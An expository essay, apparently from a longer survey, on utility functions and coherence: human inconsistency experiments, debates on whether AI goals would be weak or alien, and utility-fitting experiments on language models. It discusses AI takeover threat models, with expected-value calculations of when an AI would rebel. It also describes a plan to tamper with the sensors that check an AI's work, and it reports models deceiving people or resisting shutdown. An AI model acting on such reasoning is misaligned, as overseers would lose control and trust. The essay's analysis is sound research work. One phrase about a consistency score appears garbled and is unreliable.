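Suppose three lotteries, X, Y and Z, each pay £5 on average. If you play X and Y together, X pays more in five of the nine possible combinations. Likewise, Y pays more than Z, and Z more than X, in five combinations out of nine. Anyone who prefers the lottery more likely to pay the larger sum will therefore have preferences that form a cycle, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice on lotteries of this kind.

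These studies provide much less evidence about completeness. Most of them forced volunteers to pick one of two gambles, so someone with no preference still had to choose. Someone who picked each gamble in half of 20 trials might have been indifferent, had a preferential gap or kept changing their mind. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people report that they have no preference, but a single such report would not distinguish indifference from a gap.

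### Prices that contradict choices

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people can rank the same two bets differently depending on the question. One bet offered a high chance of a modest prize, such as a 35/36 chance of $4. The other offered a low chance of a bigger prize, such as an 11/36 chance of $16. Both carried a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet when they compared the two directly, but set a higher selling price on the riskier bet. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

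A dealer could in principle profit from this. Suppose a woman values the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $3.50, but would rather play the safer bet. The dealer sells her the long shot for $6, lets her swap it for the safer bet, and buys that back for $3.50. She has lost $2.50 and holds no bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would disappear in a properly controlled experiment, perhaps because earlier volunteers had too little reason to think about their answers. In a study published in 1979, they paid one group a flat fee and another according to how their bets turned out. When people on a flat fee chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people with money at stake.

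These people may have circular preferences, but they may also have no settled ranking and work out an answer only when someone asks. Asking about price draws attention to the size of the prize, which favours the long shot. An experimenter who asked only for prices, or only for choices, might find an orderly ranking and mistake it for the person's utility function.

People seem to become more consistent after inconsistency loses them money. In 1990 the economists Chu and Chu traded repeatedly with volunteers who showed reversals, taking money from them in the way just described, and the reversals largely stopped after a few rounds. Coherence arguments lead us to expect this kind of pressure towards consistency, which here acted on people who had been through the money pump and could see their losses.

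### How near people come to consistency

All these experiments used questions likely to produce inconsistent answers. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, instead measured how consistent ordinary people are across many similar decisions. They drew on a panel of more than 2,000 Dutch-speaking households. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide points between a blue account and a red one, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. A computer randomly set the terms of each decision. In one round, a participant might be able to have 100 points in blue, 50 in red, or some mixture.

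The researchers scored each person's consistency as 1 minus Andrews's shopping penalty for language models, so a perfectly consistent person scores 1. In a 2011 version of the study, Choi and colleagues reported an average score of 0.881, which means people wasted up to about 12 per cent of what they could have earned. About 45 per cent of participants scored above 0.95, a common threshold for near-consistency. In an earlier experiment, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley averaged 0.954.

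People with more education and higher incomes made more consistent choices, and younger people were more consistent than older ones. A consistency score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even after the researchers allowed for income and education. This fits the idea that inconsistent choices cost people money, although the study can't show that inconsistency made anyone poorer.

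The score measures consistency with some utility function over pairs of payoffs, which is a weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. Choi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not test the stricter theory. A participant could score 1 here and still give Allais's contradictory answers. She could even put all her points in red when the same round would have given her twice as many in blue, at the same odds, as long as her other choices fitted. (Mistakes like this were uncommon.)

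### Whether the brain computes a utility

A person might also have a utility function in the stronger sense, as a component of the brain that engineers would recognise if they found it in a machine. In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported evidence for something like it. They recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. A monkey's choices reveal an exchange rate between the juices, such as one drop of grape for three drops of apple. Some neurons fired at a rate that tracked the value of whatever the monkey chose, so at that exchange rate they would respond alike to one drop of grape and three of apple. Their firing did not depend on which side each juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose.

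In 2021 Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain does not, by default, choose by computing the value of each option on a common scale. Scientists infer value from choices, so any brain activity that varies with choices, such as activity involved in attention or in preparing a movement, may look like a value signal. Hayden and Niv also pointed out that an animal can learn directly what to do in each situation. A monkey that had learned to take grape juice unless offered more than three drops of apple juice would make the same choices as one that assigned each juice a value.

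Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues reported in 2020 that weak electrical stimulation of this region shifted monkeys' choices roughly as a value signal would predict. This result is harder to dismiss as a correlation, and it makes it likely that value plays some role in the juice task. But the task involves only two goods and a lot of practice, so it doesn't show that a single scale covers everything a monkey wants, let alone everything a person weighs when choosing a career.

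Resolving the dispute also would not by itself show whether people choose consistently. A brain that computes values, as Padoa-Schioppa proposes, could still choose inconsistently because the values change with attention or with the other options on offer. Even if Hayden and Niv are right that the brain does not compute values, it could learn habits orderly enough for a utility function to describe them perfectly.

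### From human inconsistency to artificial intelligence

Critics of the forecast that AI will maximise utility often appeal to people:

1. Humans are generally intelligent.
2. Humans do not have a utility function.
3. Therefore, general intelligence does not require a utility function.

Defenders of expected utility can challenge the second premise by describing outcomes more fully. Someone who gives up a sure million and wins nothing may feel foolish, which makes that outcome worse than winning nothing in Allais's second question. If it has a utility of −*r* instead of 0, the two choices together require only that

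0.11*m* < 0.10*h* < 0.11*m* + 0.01*r*

For example, with *m* = 10, *h* = 12 and *r* = 20, the three terms are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and the contradiction is gone. Regret is a good explanation if there is separate evidence that people expect it. If researchers add regret, or anything else, only when a choice doesn't fit, they are using Shah's recipe for the twitching robot. Premise 2 then becomes false, but we learn nothing about people from its being false.

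Another defence is that people have a utility function at each moment, which changes over time. By itself, this claim rules out hardly any behaviour. Regenwetter and colleagues gave a version that rules out some behaviour by limiting choice frequencies, but it concerns only transitive rankings. The defence also concedes that people lack the single fixed utility function that the original forecast assumed an AI would have. An agent whose function keeps changing would not protect its present goals the way Omohundro's chess robot does.

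The argument therefore refutes the claim that a generally intelligent agent must have a single, stable utility function. But we can't use it to predict what AI developers will build, because evolution produced human preferences under constraints that may not apply to AI training. Similarly, large animals move without wheels, but people build vehicles with them. Defenders of coherence arguments can also accept that general intelligence doesn't require such a utility function and say that their arguments were always about systems more capable than people.

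That answer is more plausible if people become more consistent as they become more competent. The economist John List found some evidence that they do. At a sports-card show, he gave each participant one of two souvenirs of similar value, picked at random, and offered to exchange it for the other. If owning a souvenir didn't affect how much people wanted it, about half should have accepted. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors did, compared with nearly half of professional dealers. List and a colleague later put Allais-type questions to traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. The traders gave contradictory answers less often than students, though some still did.

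The evidence on stakes gives the defender less support. Grether and Plott's volunteers were no more consistent when real money was at stake, and people are more likely to show the Allais pattern when the imaginary sums are large. Experience seems to help most when people repeatedly make the same kind of trade and can see what a mistake costs, as the dealers did. This matches Bales's expectation that AI would be most consistent in common situations where exploitation is a serious risk.

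Even if AI systems were as inconsistent as humans, that would not be very reassuring. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) treats utility maximisation as an ideal that real systems approach to different degrees. She thinks people may not be very close to it, but that they already "seem enough like utility-maximizers" to be alarming. Someone who gives Allais's contradictory answers can still plan for decades and outwit rivals. Premise 2 is compatible with all of this, so anyone arguing from human inconsistency to safety must also argue that human ambitions are limited or that AI would share the limits.

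Comparisons with other animals give some reason to doubt that more intelligent agents are more consistent. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that many animals come close to satisfying the conditions of expected utility theory, while humans violate them in various ways. This may be because a more intelligent agent notices more distinctions and forms preferences about them, which gives it more opportunities to contradict itself. A person who cares about fairness, regret and other people's opinions as well as food has more preferences that can conflict than an animal that cares only about the amount of food. Bales calls this only suggestive.

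The animal evidence is mixed. In a 2001 experiment by the biologist Thomas Waite, jays chose between piles of raisins, with the larger piles further inside a tube. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the results using the test they had used on people, and found that 4 of the 12 birds violated the limits significantly, a far higher proportion than among their human volunteers. The jays had to weigh food against distance, much as Tversky's students had to weigh prizes against the chances of winning them. Animals may look consistent mainly because experimenters usually offer them simple choices, and people might look just as consistent if they only had to compare two kinds of juice.

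## Arguments over whether AI goals would be weak and humanlike

Much of human motivation is weak, short-lived or limited by other desires, and some writers expect AI systems' goals to be similar. A man may want to learn Italian for twenty years and never open a textbook. He wants lunch badly at noon and has forgotten about it by two. He would like more money, but he leaves work at six because he also wants to see his children and get some sleep. Other writers expect an AI to pursue its goals with a persistence that few people could match, and to have goals that few people would recognise. This dispute is separate from the one about utility functions, because how consistent an agent is doesn't determine how strongly it pursues its goals.

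### How a goal can be weak

A goal can be weak in at least five ways:

- Low effort: the agent acts on the goal only when doing so costs little. The man might watch an Italian film if one happens to be on.
- Early satisfaction: the agent stops once it has enough, as he does after lunch.
- Short horizon: the agent cares only about results that come soon. A cook who wants to get through tonight's orders has no reason to buy a farm.
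- Narrow context: the agent pursues the goal only in certain settings. A fierce tennis player may not mind losing to his daughter at cards.
- Being outweighed: the agent wants something, but its other wants or scruples prevail. A salesman may long for a bonus and still refuse to forge a signature to get it.

These weaknesses can disappear under different conditions. The man neglects Italian because studying would take up his evenings. An AI that could run another copy of itself for a few pence would give up much less, so it might spend thousands of hours on a goal that a person would neglect. Satisfaction can also be incomplete. Someone who has eaten enough today may still fill a freezer because he isn't certain of eating next month. If the salesman lost his scruples, his wish for a bonus would be as strong as before but much more dangerous.

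### Designs that could produce weak goals

Richard Loosemore, an AI developer, argued in 2014 that the best-known disaster stories rely on a design that practical builders would never use. In one story, an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The AI has one goal and uses strict logic to work out how to achieve it. Loosemore thought that in a real AI, a huge number of weak constraints would act at once to shape the plan. He compared this to running an image-recognition network backwards. Such a network reduces thousands of points of light to a few abstract ideas, such as "dog". A planner could start with a few abstract ideas, such as "make these people happy", and add more and more detail until everything fitted together reasonably well.

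In this design, everything the system knows about happiness has a small influence on the plan, and no single goal could override all the others. The system knows that people hate being drugged against their will, so the drip would fit badly with the rest of its knowledge, and it would choose something else.

Loosemore assumes that what the system knows about people affects what it chooses. But a program could predict people's objections perfectly and still choose the plan that scored highest on some other measure. Similarly, biologists know that the sex drive evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway.

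During a debate about Loosemore's paper, one participant gave a simpler example of a harmless goal. We could say that a route-finding program wants short journeys, but it will never blackmail a president into building a road. It chooses only among existing roads, so its goal has a narrow context.

Grace suggests that many useful AI systems could be weak pseudo-agents. A pseudo-agent pushes towards some outcome without being a true utility maximiser, and on her account every real agent is one. A weak pseudo-agent acts less like a utility maximiser than a human does. A thermostat is at the bottom of the range. A system that also opens and closes the windows is further along, and one that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading your house, paying for research and building a mining empire is much further along.

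Grace's example is a house-tidying robot made of a vast number of reflexes, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It might keep a house tidy very reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to tidy, and it would have no reason to make itself more consistent unless one of its reflexes happened to lead there. In 2022 she guessed that training was producing something closer to this robot than to a maximiser, though she added that the systems of the time were not the main worry.

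She also doubts that customers would pay for the strongest possible agents. Customers want to give an AI an objective and leave the strategy to it, which favours strong goals. But they will also want to avoid maximisers if one with a slightly wrong goal does a lot of damage. She observes that employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. So she expects the market to settle on a moderate level of agency, although it may be higher than is good for society because some of the harm would fall on non-customers.

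Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, published in 2022, explains how training might produce goals that apply only in narrow contexts. A shard is a learned part of an agent's decision-making that becomes active in particular circumstances. Suppose a baby drinks some juice and enjoys it. Its brain strengthens whatever led to the juice, at first little more than reaching for a carton it can see. As the child learns to plan, this shard starts to favour plans that lead to juice, but mainly when something reminds the child of juice. An adult has many shards, which jointly influence each decision. Pope and Turner think reinforcement learning could build an AI's motives in the same way, so that the AI would want various things that had led to reward without wanting reward itself.

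Shard theory also allows for strong goals. A shard that was active whenever the agent made long-range plans could keep other shards from ever being activated, just as a person on a diet can avoid walking past the bakery. Such a shard might eventually control most of what the agent did.

In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents would be safer than systems trained directly by reward. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and act, and keeps its beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary sentences. They drew on a simulated town where researchers from Stanford and Google had put 25 such agents. The researchers told one agent that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited others, who passed on the news, and five of the twelve invited agents came. Of the seven who stayed away, four behaved like people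 with a weak goal. When asked, they said they were interested in going, but they had made no plan to go.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that developers can tell such an agent in words what to want, that the language model will interpret those words sensibly, and that developers can read the agent's plans afterwards. This is an advantage as long as the written goals and plans control the agent's behaviour. But the language model also has tendencies from its training, and the agent may act on those without writing them down. The advantage has probably shrunk since 2023, because developers now train agents heavily by rewarding them for finishing tasks.

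### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

An AI might also have unintended goals that are easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compares such goals to hunger. Being hungry doesn't make anyone a bad person, but almost anyone would lie or steal to avoid starving, so stable societies try to ensure that people can eat without doing either. If training has left an AI wanting high scores from the program that grades its work, the paper proposes giving it those scores for as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

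To find out how much to pay, developers would offer the AI a choice between a sure payment and a gamble, such as a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. When the AI no longer minds which it gets, the payment is worth 99 per cent as much to it as that thing. It would then rebel to get the thing only if

chance of success > 0.99 × confidence that the developers will pay

An AI that fully trusted its developers would therefore need a better than 99 per cent chance of success. If it were only 80 per cent confident that they would pay, it would need only about a 79 per cent chance, so the scheme depends on developers keeping their promises.

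Some modest-sounding goals are hard to satisfy. An AI that wants high scores for their own sake is easy to satisfy, but one that wants them because they will shape its next version wants influence. For other goals, it is hard to measure how much the AI values them. If every copy of an AI wanted its developers to store it permanently, the developers couldn't honestly offer storage repeatedly at different odds, because they would ultimately either store it or not.

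Satisfying an AI's unintended desires could also make it more dangerous. If nine tenths of its unintended motivation were a wish for high scores and one tenth a wish for power, then once it had the scores, the wish for power would drive its behavior. It would still risk losing its scores if someone caught it, however. The AI might also become lazy, and training it to work harder might make it harder to satisfy. Redwood Research compares this to training a dog. A hungry dog works hard for a trainer who holds the food, but not when it is out of the trainer's sight and has found a spilled bag. Developers who want AI to do research they cannot easily check are like a trainer who can't see the dog. For this kind of work, they might do better with an AI that is already satisfied and has some wish to help.

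*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that each extra unit of resources matters less to them than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose it values money by its square root, and that a rebellion would have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of winning it $1 billion. An AI that valued every dollar equally would need more than $100,000 to give up the attempt. For the cautious AI, the attempt is worth

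1/10,000 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 3.16

which is also the value of a sure $10. An AI like this satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, so its coherence does not make it ambitious.

The same AI would need $250 million, however, if it had an even chance of success. The payments also work only while developers control most of what the AI can get. An AI that had escaped and was earning its own money would have little reason to care about their offers. Caution could even encourage rebellion if the AI thought people were handling some danger badly and that it would be safer if it dealt with the danger itself.

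### Whether weak goals would stay weak

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI researchers who replied to Grace in 2022, think a system's danger depends on how difficult its tasks are. A weak pseudo-agent could drive a car across town. But if people asked for something humanity does not know how to do, such as preventing all disease, any system that reliably succeeded would have to find new methods, and some of those would involve gathering resources or manipulating people. Competition would also make tasks harder. Placing advertisements well might be enough to win an election at first, but not once the other side had an AI that did the same.

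A system can find new ways to reach a goal without searching every kind of way, though. A program that designs proteins may produce molecules that no chemist would have thought of, but it will never search for ways to influence people. Jenner and Treutlein accept that a system could in principle pursue hard objectives safely. They claim that nobody yet knows how to build one for objectives that require action across the whole world, and their argument is persuasive for those objectives.

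Another reply is that weak agents would be only a first generation. An AI that could improve itself would keep making changes until it saw no inconsistency left to fix, and because it would be cleverer than people, they would see none either. Grace had already questioned this with an example of an AI that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict and decides to value oranges and pears equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She suspects that most repairs would work better than this one.

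Even if every repair worked, a consistent AI could still be easily satisfied or care only about this week. Self-improvement is a bigger threat to goals that apply only in certain settings, because an AI in one of those settings might try to make itself want the same thing everywhere. The reply also raises the concern that any long-term goals in the mixture would grow at the expense of short-term ones, since only long-term goals give the AI a reason to shape its future self. It acknowledges that market forces might matter more if change came slowly and many weak agents were building their successors.

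The AI researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Grace that an AI need not be zealous, but he thinks that some developer will eventually build one that is, and that this becomes more likely as more groups build advanced AI. The other systems would then have to stop it. He sees a tension in hoping that they could, because people call weak agents harmless on the grounds that they don't plan far ahead, then count on them to foresee and block a zealous AI's plans. Weak agents might still manage it. Police officers with families and hobbies catch people who are far more obsessed than they are, partly because there are many officers and the law is on their side, but a zealous AI would need to succeed only once.

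Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow AI safety researcher, expect training to strengthen an AI's weak goals. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. To succeed, the AI might have to keep going when experiments fail, decide what it needs to learn and change its plans. Companies want AI to solve hard problems, so they will reward these habits, and the AI will become more driven even if nobody intends it. The AI could be driven without feeling determined, just as the chess computer Deep Blue played chess without feeling any passion for it.

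This is a good argument against expecting low effort from AI, at least on tasks that developers reward, but it has less force against the other kinds of weakness. An AI could work tirelessly on a drug trial without caring what happens after the trial ends. Evolution, by contrast, gave humans drives for food and friendship that last a lifetime.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a trained AI would probably be ambitious, because it would have a large and messy collection of preferences, of which "at least one is likely to be open-ended". The AI could always satisfy that preference slightly better by using more matter and energy, or make itself slightly more certain of keeping what it had. Its preferences as a whole would therefore never be fully satisfied, even if the others were easy to satisfy.

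The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he published his answer in 2025, accepts that such a preference might give an AI some reason to seize power. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that it doesn't follow that the AI would act on it. The AI's choice would also depend on how content it was with its lawful options, how much it disliked the means of taking power, and how badly it wanted to avoid the consequences of failure. Suppose obeying is worth 100 to an AI, a successful takeover 101, and a failed one 0. It would try only if its chance of success was above

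100/101 ≈ 99 per cent

If the AI disliked the deceit needed to take power enough to take 5 points off the value of any attempt, it would never try. But if it had no such dislike and was practically certain to succeed, a gain of a single point would be enough. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how easy taking power would be. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a superintelligence that could do it very easily, while Carlsmith is mostly concerned with less powerful systems, which people could use to help make later ones safe.

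Carlsmith takes more seriously the worry that developers will give AI ambitious goals on purpose. Companies will want systems that work towards results over years. He sees much less commercial demand for systems that care about every galaxy until the end of time. He also thinks a system that pursues a distant result because someone told it to may differ from one that wants the result for its own sake. Even so, some AI systems will need enough ambition that developers will have to rely on other motives to keep that ambition in check.

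### Why AI goals might be alien

An AI could have strong goals that people would share, or weak ones that they would find bizarre. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the examples of an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach, calculate the digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible. He thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like these than one with humanlike values, because nobody knows how to write human values in code.

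The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which goals training will produce. Bostrom still thought people could predict something about an AI's goals from what skilled designers intended, from the instrumental aims that many goals share, or from a human template. An AI made by copying a human brain, for example, might inherit human motives. Language models are not copies of brains, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and much of the later disagreement is about how much they inherit from it.

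Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to inherit little that matters from human motivation. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another supplement to their book, they argue that a mind could do the work of human feelings in other ways. People investigate odd things because they feel curious, but a different mind could estimate what the information was worth, without needing to enjoy finding out. If a discoloured patch of ground had a 1 per cent chance of hiding £1,000, and digging would take £5 worth of time, the expected gain would be £10, so the mind would dig. It might learn from experience that squawking noises in the bathroom are usually worth investigating and that discoloured ground usually isn't.

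They say the same about boredom. An AI that wanted to eat tasty cheesecake and controlled a billion galaxies might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, so that it wouldn't settle on one out of ignorance of better ones. After that, it would make the best cheesecake over and over forever. It would know that a human would find this unbearably dull, but that would give it no reason to stop.

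Yudkowsky and Soares argue that promising such an AI more happiness would not persuade it to adopt human feelings. They compare the offer to a pill that would make a person care about nothing except making tiny titanium cubes. Anyone who took the pill would be glad afterwards and would refuse to change back, but that is no reason to take it now. An AI that wanted titanium cubes would likewise have no reason to accept our offer of happiness, since time spent being happy would mean fewer cubes.

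These examples work well against the idea that intelligence brings human feelings with it. They are weaker as a forecast of what AI will value, because they start with a mind that has no human feelings and show that it would not acquire them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language models may come to value for their own sake some things that were once only useful, as people did, but they still expect the resulting values to be strange.

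### Reward functions and human writing

Byrnes thinks that whether an AI's goals would resemble human ones depends largely on the reward function its developers write. He studies a hypothetical kind of AI that would learn roughly as the human brain does. He thinks people have something like a built-in reward function, and that two parts of it explain much of their decency. One part makes it pleasant when others feel good and unpleasant when they suffer. The other makes it pleasant to have the approval of people we admire, which grows into pride, a conscience and respect for norms. Developers might be able to give an AI something similar and leave out teenage angst, bloodlust and the pursuit of status.

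Neither part would be safe alone. An AI moved only by sympathy might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that also wanting people's approval would restrain it, but he finds the combined effect very hard to predict. Small errors in what triggers the reward could matter too. If the reward were triggered too easily, the AI might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears, and if it were triggered too rarely, the AI might care as little about humans as most humans care about bacteria. Even exact copies of human drives might have different effects in an AI without a human body or childhood. Byrnes thinks that developers who built such an AI without solving these problems would probably cause human extinction.

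Language models acquire much of their character before reinforcement learning begins, which makes it harder to apply Byrnes's account to them. Carlsmith emphasises that the models learn early on what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Evolution could not have made our ancestors aim at spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes, but developers can at least try to attach an AI's motives to concepts it already has. Understanding honesty doesn't make a system honest, but a system is more likely to form a motive around a concept it already has than around one it would have to invent.

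He also thinks pessimists are unfair to treat each strange incident as evidence that alignment (making AI want what its developers intend) is hard while disregarding the many cases in which models behave well in unfamiliar situations. As of 2025, most of the cases he knew of in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown involved goals that people could understand, such as finishing a task or preventing harm. But he found some models' written reasoning creepy and alien, and he thinks it quite plausible that their motives would turn out to be strange if researchers understood them better. Research on the characters that language models learn from human text, and on the models' internal workings, bears on this question more directly.

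Grace argues that learned values might be close enough to human ones to be safe. Writers often call human values fragile, because a future designed without one of them, such as a dislike of boredom, could be terrible. She replies that a human face is fragile in this sense too, since it looks wrong without a nose, but programs trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Omitting a whole feature is a mistake people make when they work from memory. People's values also differ, and a future run by an AI that differed from us by no more than that might be no worse than one run by other people.

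Whether this is right depends on what kind of errors remain after training. Suppose an AI scores every plan within one point of its true value. The plan it scores highest can then be at most two points worse than the best one, because the AI can overrate its choice by one point and underrate the best plan by one. Jenner and Treutlein accept this, but they expect scores that are nearly perfect for ordinary plans and wildly wrong for a few. Their example is a plan to take over the cameras and sensors people use to check the AI's work, so that everything looks fine. If people reward what looks good to them, this plan gets a high score, although its true value is terrible. A system that searches hard for high scores is especially likely to find it.

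They make the same point about faces. A program that imitates photographs of faces produces images close to real ones. If engineers instead search for the image that a face detector rates most highly, the result does not look like a face. A language model that imitates people is like the program that imitates photographs, and reinforcement learning makes it more like the search for the highest-rated image.

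### Whether safe goals have to be humanlike

Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about alien goals comes from unnecessarily requiring an AI's values to be almost exactly right. That precision would be necessary if people let an AI reshape the universe to suit its values. He would rather build AI that follows instructions and refuses to take power, and he thinks such an AI could have quite peculiar motives. Altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool image classifiers, so classifiers evidently don't process images as people do, but many are reliable enough for practical use. Likewise, an AI's refusal to deceive its developers could come from something unlike a human conscience, as long as it refused in the situations it actually met.

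The refusals Carlsmith means, such as a refusal to lie, concern the AI's own conduct, just as a person might refuse to rob one bank even to stop a gang from robbing two. Some writers on AI safety have dismissed such motives as incoherent because no single, simple utility function explains them over time. Carlsmith answers that the AI could be consistent at every moment if its utility function changed, so that on Monday it cared about not lying on Monday and on Tuesday about not lying on Tuesday. No coherence theorem forbids this. Even if the AI lost something by changing in this way, the loss might be too small for anyone to bother removing. He remarks that people who want to get ahead usually gain more from public speaking classes than from making their preferences immune to money pumps.

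Carlsmith is more concerned about the ordinary problem of an AI's goals conflicting with the limits on its behavior. If an AI wants to make money but must obey the law, the law will limit what it can do, and the better it is at making money, the more often it will find options that are nearly illegal. An AI that refuses to lie might learn to mislead people with true statements. Strange motives make this problem worse because the people who rely on them cannot easily guess where they will fail. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that alien motives could be safe for a while, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them in systems smarter than people and wants to stop doing so as soon as possible.

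### Whether language models have motives at all

Some critics reject the whole discussion as it applies to language models because, in their view, these models produce likely continuations of text and don't want anything. Emily Bender and her colleagues gave the best-known version of this argument in 2021, when they called such models "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability, without any meaning behind them. In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed describing chatbots as playing roles. On their account, a chatbot that asks its user not to switch it off is playing a character who wants to live, as many characters in its training text do.

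Models often deny having motives. In two trials, Claude Opus 4.6 was told about the Redwood Research proposal and offered a choice of payments. Both times it said it didn't think it had hidden preferences of the kind described. In one trial it still chose a donation to charity over a chance at whatever else it might want, and in the other it declined to choose. These answers are weak evidence, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves, and a model with unwanted motives might have reason to hide them.

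Whether the critics are right depends on what they mean by a motive. If a motive has to be a feeling, language models may well have none. Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player, has none either, but its opponents still do best to assume that it will try to win. If a motive is a tendency to bring about some result in varied circumstances, we can find out whether a model has one only by testing it in varied circumstances. Shanahan and his colleagues warned that a chatbot merely playing a character with an instinct for survival could do as much damage as a real person under threat, if it could send emails or spend money.

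Role-play does suggest how such a motive might be weak. An actor playing Macbeth wants the crown only until the curtain falls, and he will not injure anyone to get it. A model's goals might similarly change with its role, or appear in its words but not its actions. Researchers can test this by checking whether a model will give up something else to pursue its stated goal, and whether it still pursues that goal when they give it a different role.

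## Experiments on whether language models choose consistently

If someone asks a language model whether it would rather have a kayak or a parrot, it will usually answer, but that answer may reflect a settled preference, the wording of the question or chance. Researchers therefore ask a model about many pairs of outcomes and check whether a single utility function fits its answers. These tests measure consistency but don't show whether a model would act to get what it says it prefers.

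### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid strike. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the labels because models sometimes favour one letter whatever the outcome.

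The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so a program chose pairs as the experiment went on. It favoured outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons and whose utilities seemed close.

The next step is to fit a random utility model, with its single ranking and random noise. The version here goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average, μ, with a standard deviation of σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

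P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts the size of the gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 84 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 98 per cent. For example, a computer might find that these values fit a model's answers best:

| Outcome | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| A flat in New York | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| A kayak | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $10 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

For the flat and the kayak, the difference in μ is 1 and the square root is also 1, so the model should choose the flat 84 per cent of the time.

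Any set of answers has some best fit, so the researchers test the fit on pairs they left out. If they had left out the choice between the flat and the $10, the values above would predict that the model takes the flat 96 per cent of the time. If it usually took the $10 instead, while still preferring the flat to the kayak and the kayak to the $10, its choices would form a cycle that no values of μ could reproduce.

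The accuracy score is the share of held-out pairs for which the fit predicts the more frequent choice. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. In this score, an outcome the model chose 51 per cent of the time counts the same as one it always chose.

### How consistency changed with scale

Mazeika and colleagues report results for 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, although their appendix lists 33 models. The models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

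The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for more capable models, whose answers were also firmer and less contradictory. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices.

This is a large improvement, but the model could still be exploited. There are about 20.7 million possible triples of 500 outcomes, so a cycle rate of just under 1 per cent would leave roughly 200,000 cycles, and a vendor would need only one to exploit the model. How much the model lost would depend on the strength of its preferences among the outcomes in that cycle.

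The researchers also tested whether the models valued lotteries at their expected utility. If $100 had a fitted utility of 0.5 and nothing had a utility of −1.5, an even chance of either should have a utility of −0.5. They estimated the lottery's actual utility by having the model compare it with other outcomes. The average gap between the expected and estimated utilities was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the model had to judge the probabilities itself. For example, a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should have a utility equal to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances.

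The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem derives the distances between utilities from choices between lotteries, whereas this test infers them from how often a model's choice between two outcomes varies. An agent could maximise expected utility perfectly and still fail the test if the randomness in its choices did not match the fitted statistical model. The shrinking errors are good evidence that the answers are orderly, but they do not measure how far a model is from satisfying the independence and continuity conditions.

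Another test examined whether the value a model assigns to a situation matches the chance that it leads to a good outcome. In each of 20 short scenarios, two starting situations led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a situation with a 70 per cent chance of the good ending should be worth 0.7. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, such as by making hard work reduce the chance of a promotion, so it probably depended on the models' knowledge of the world.

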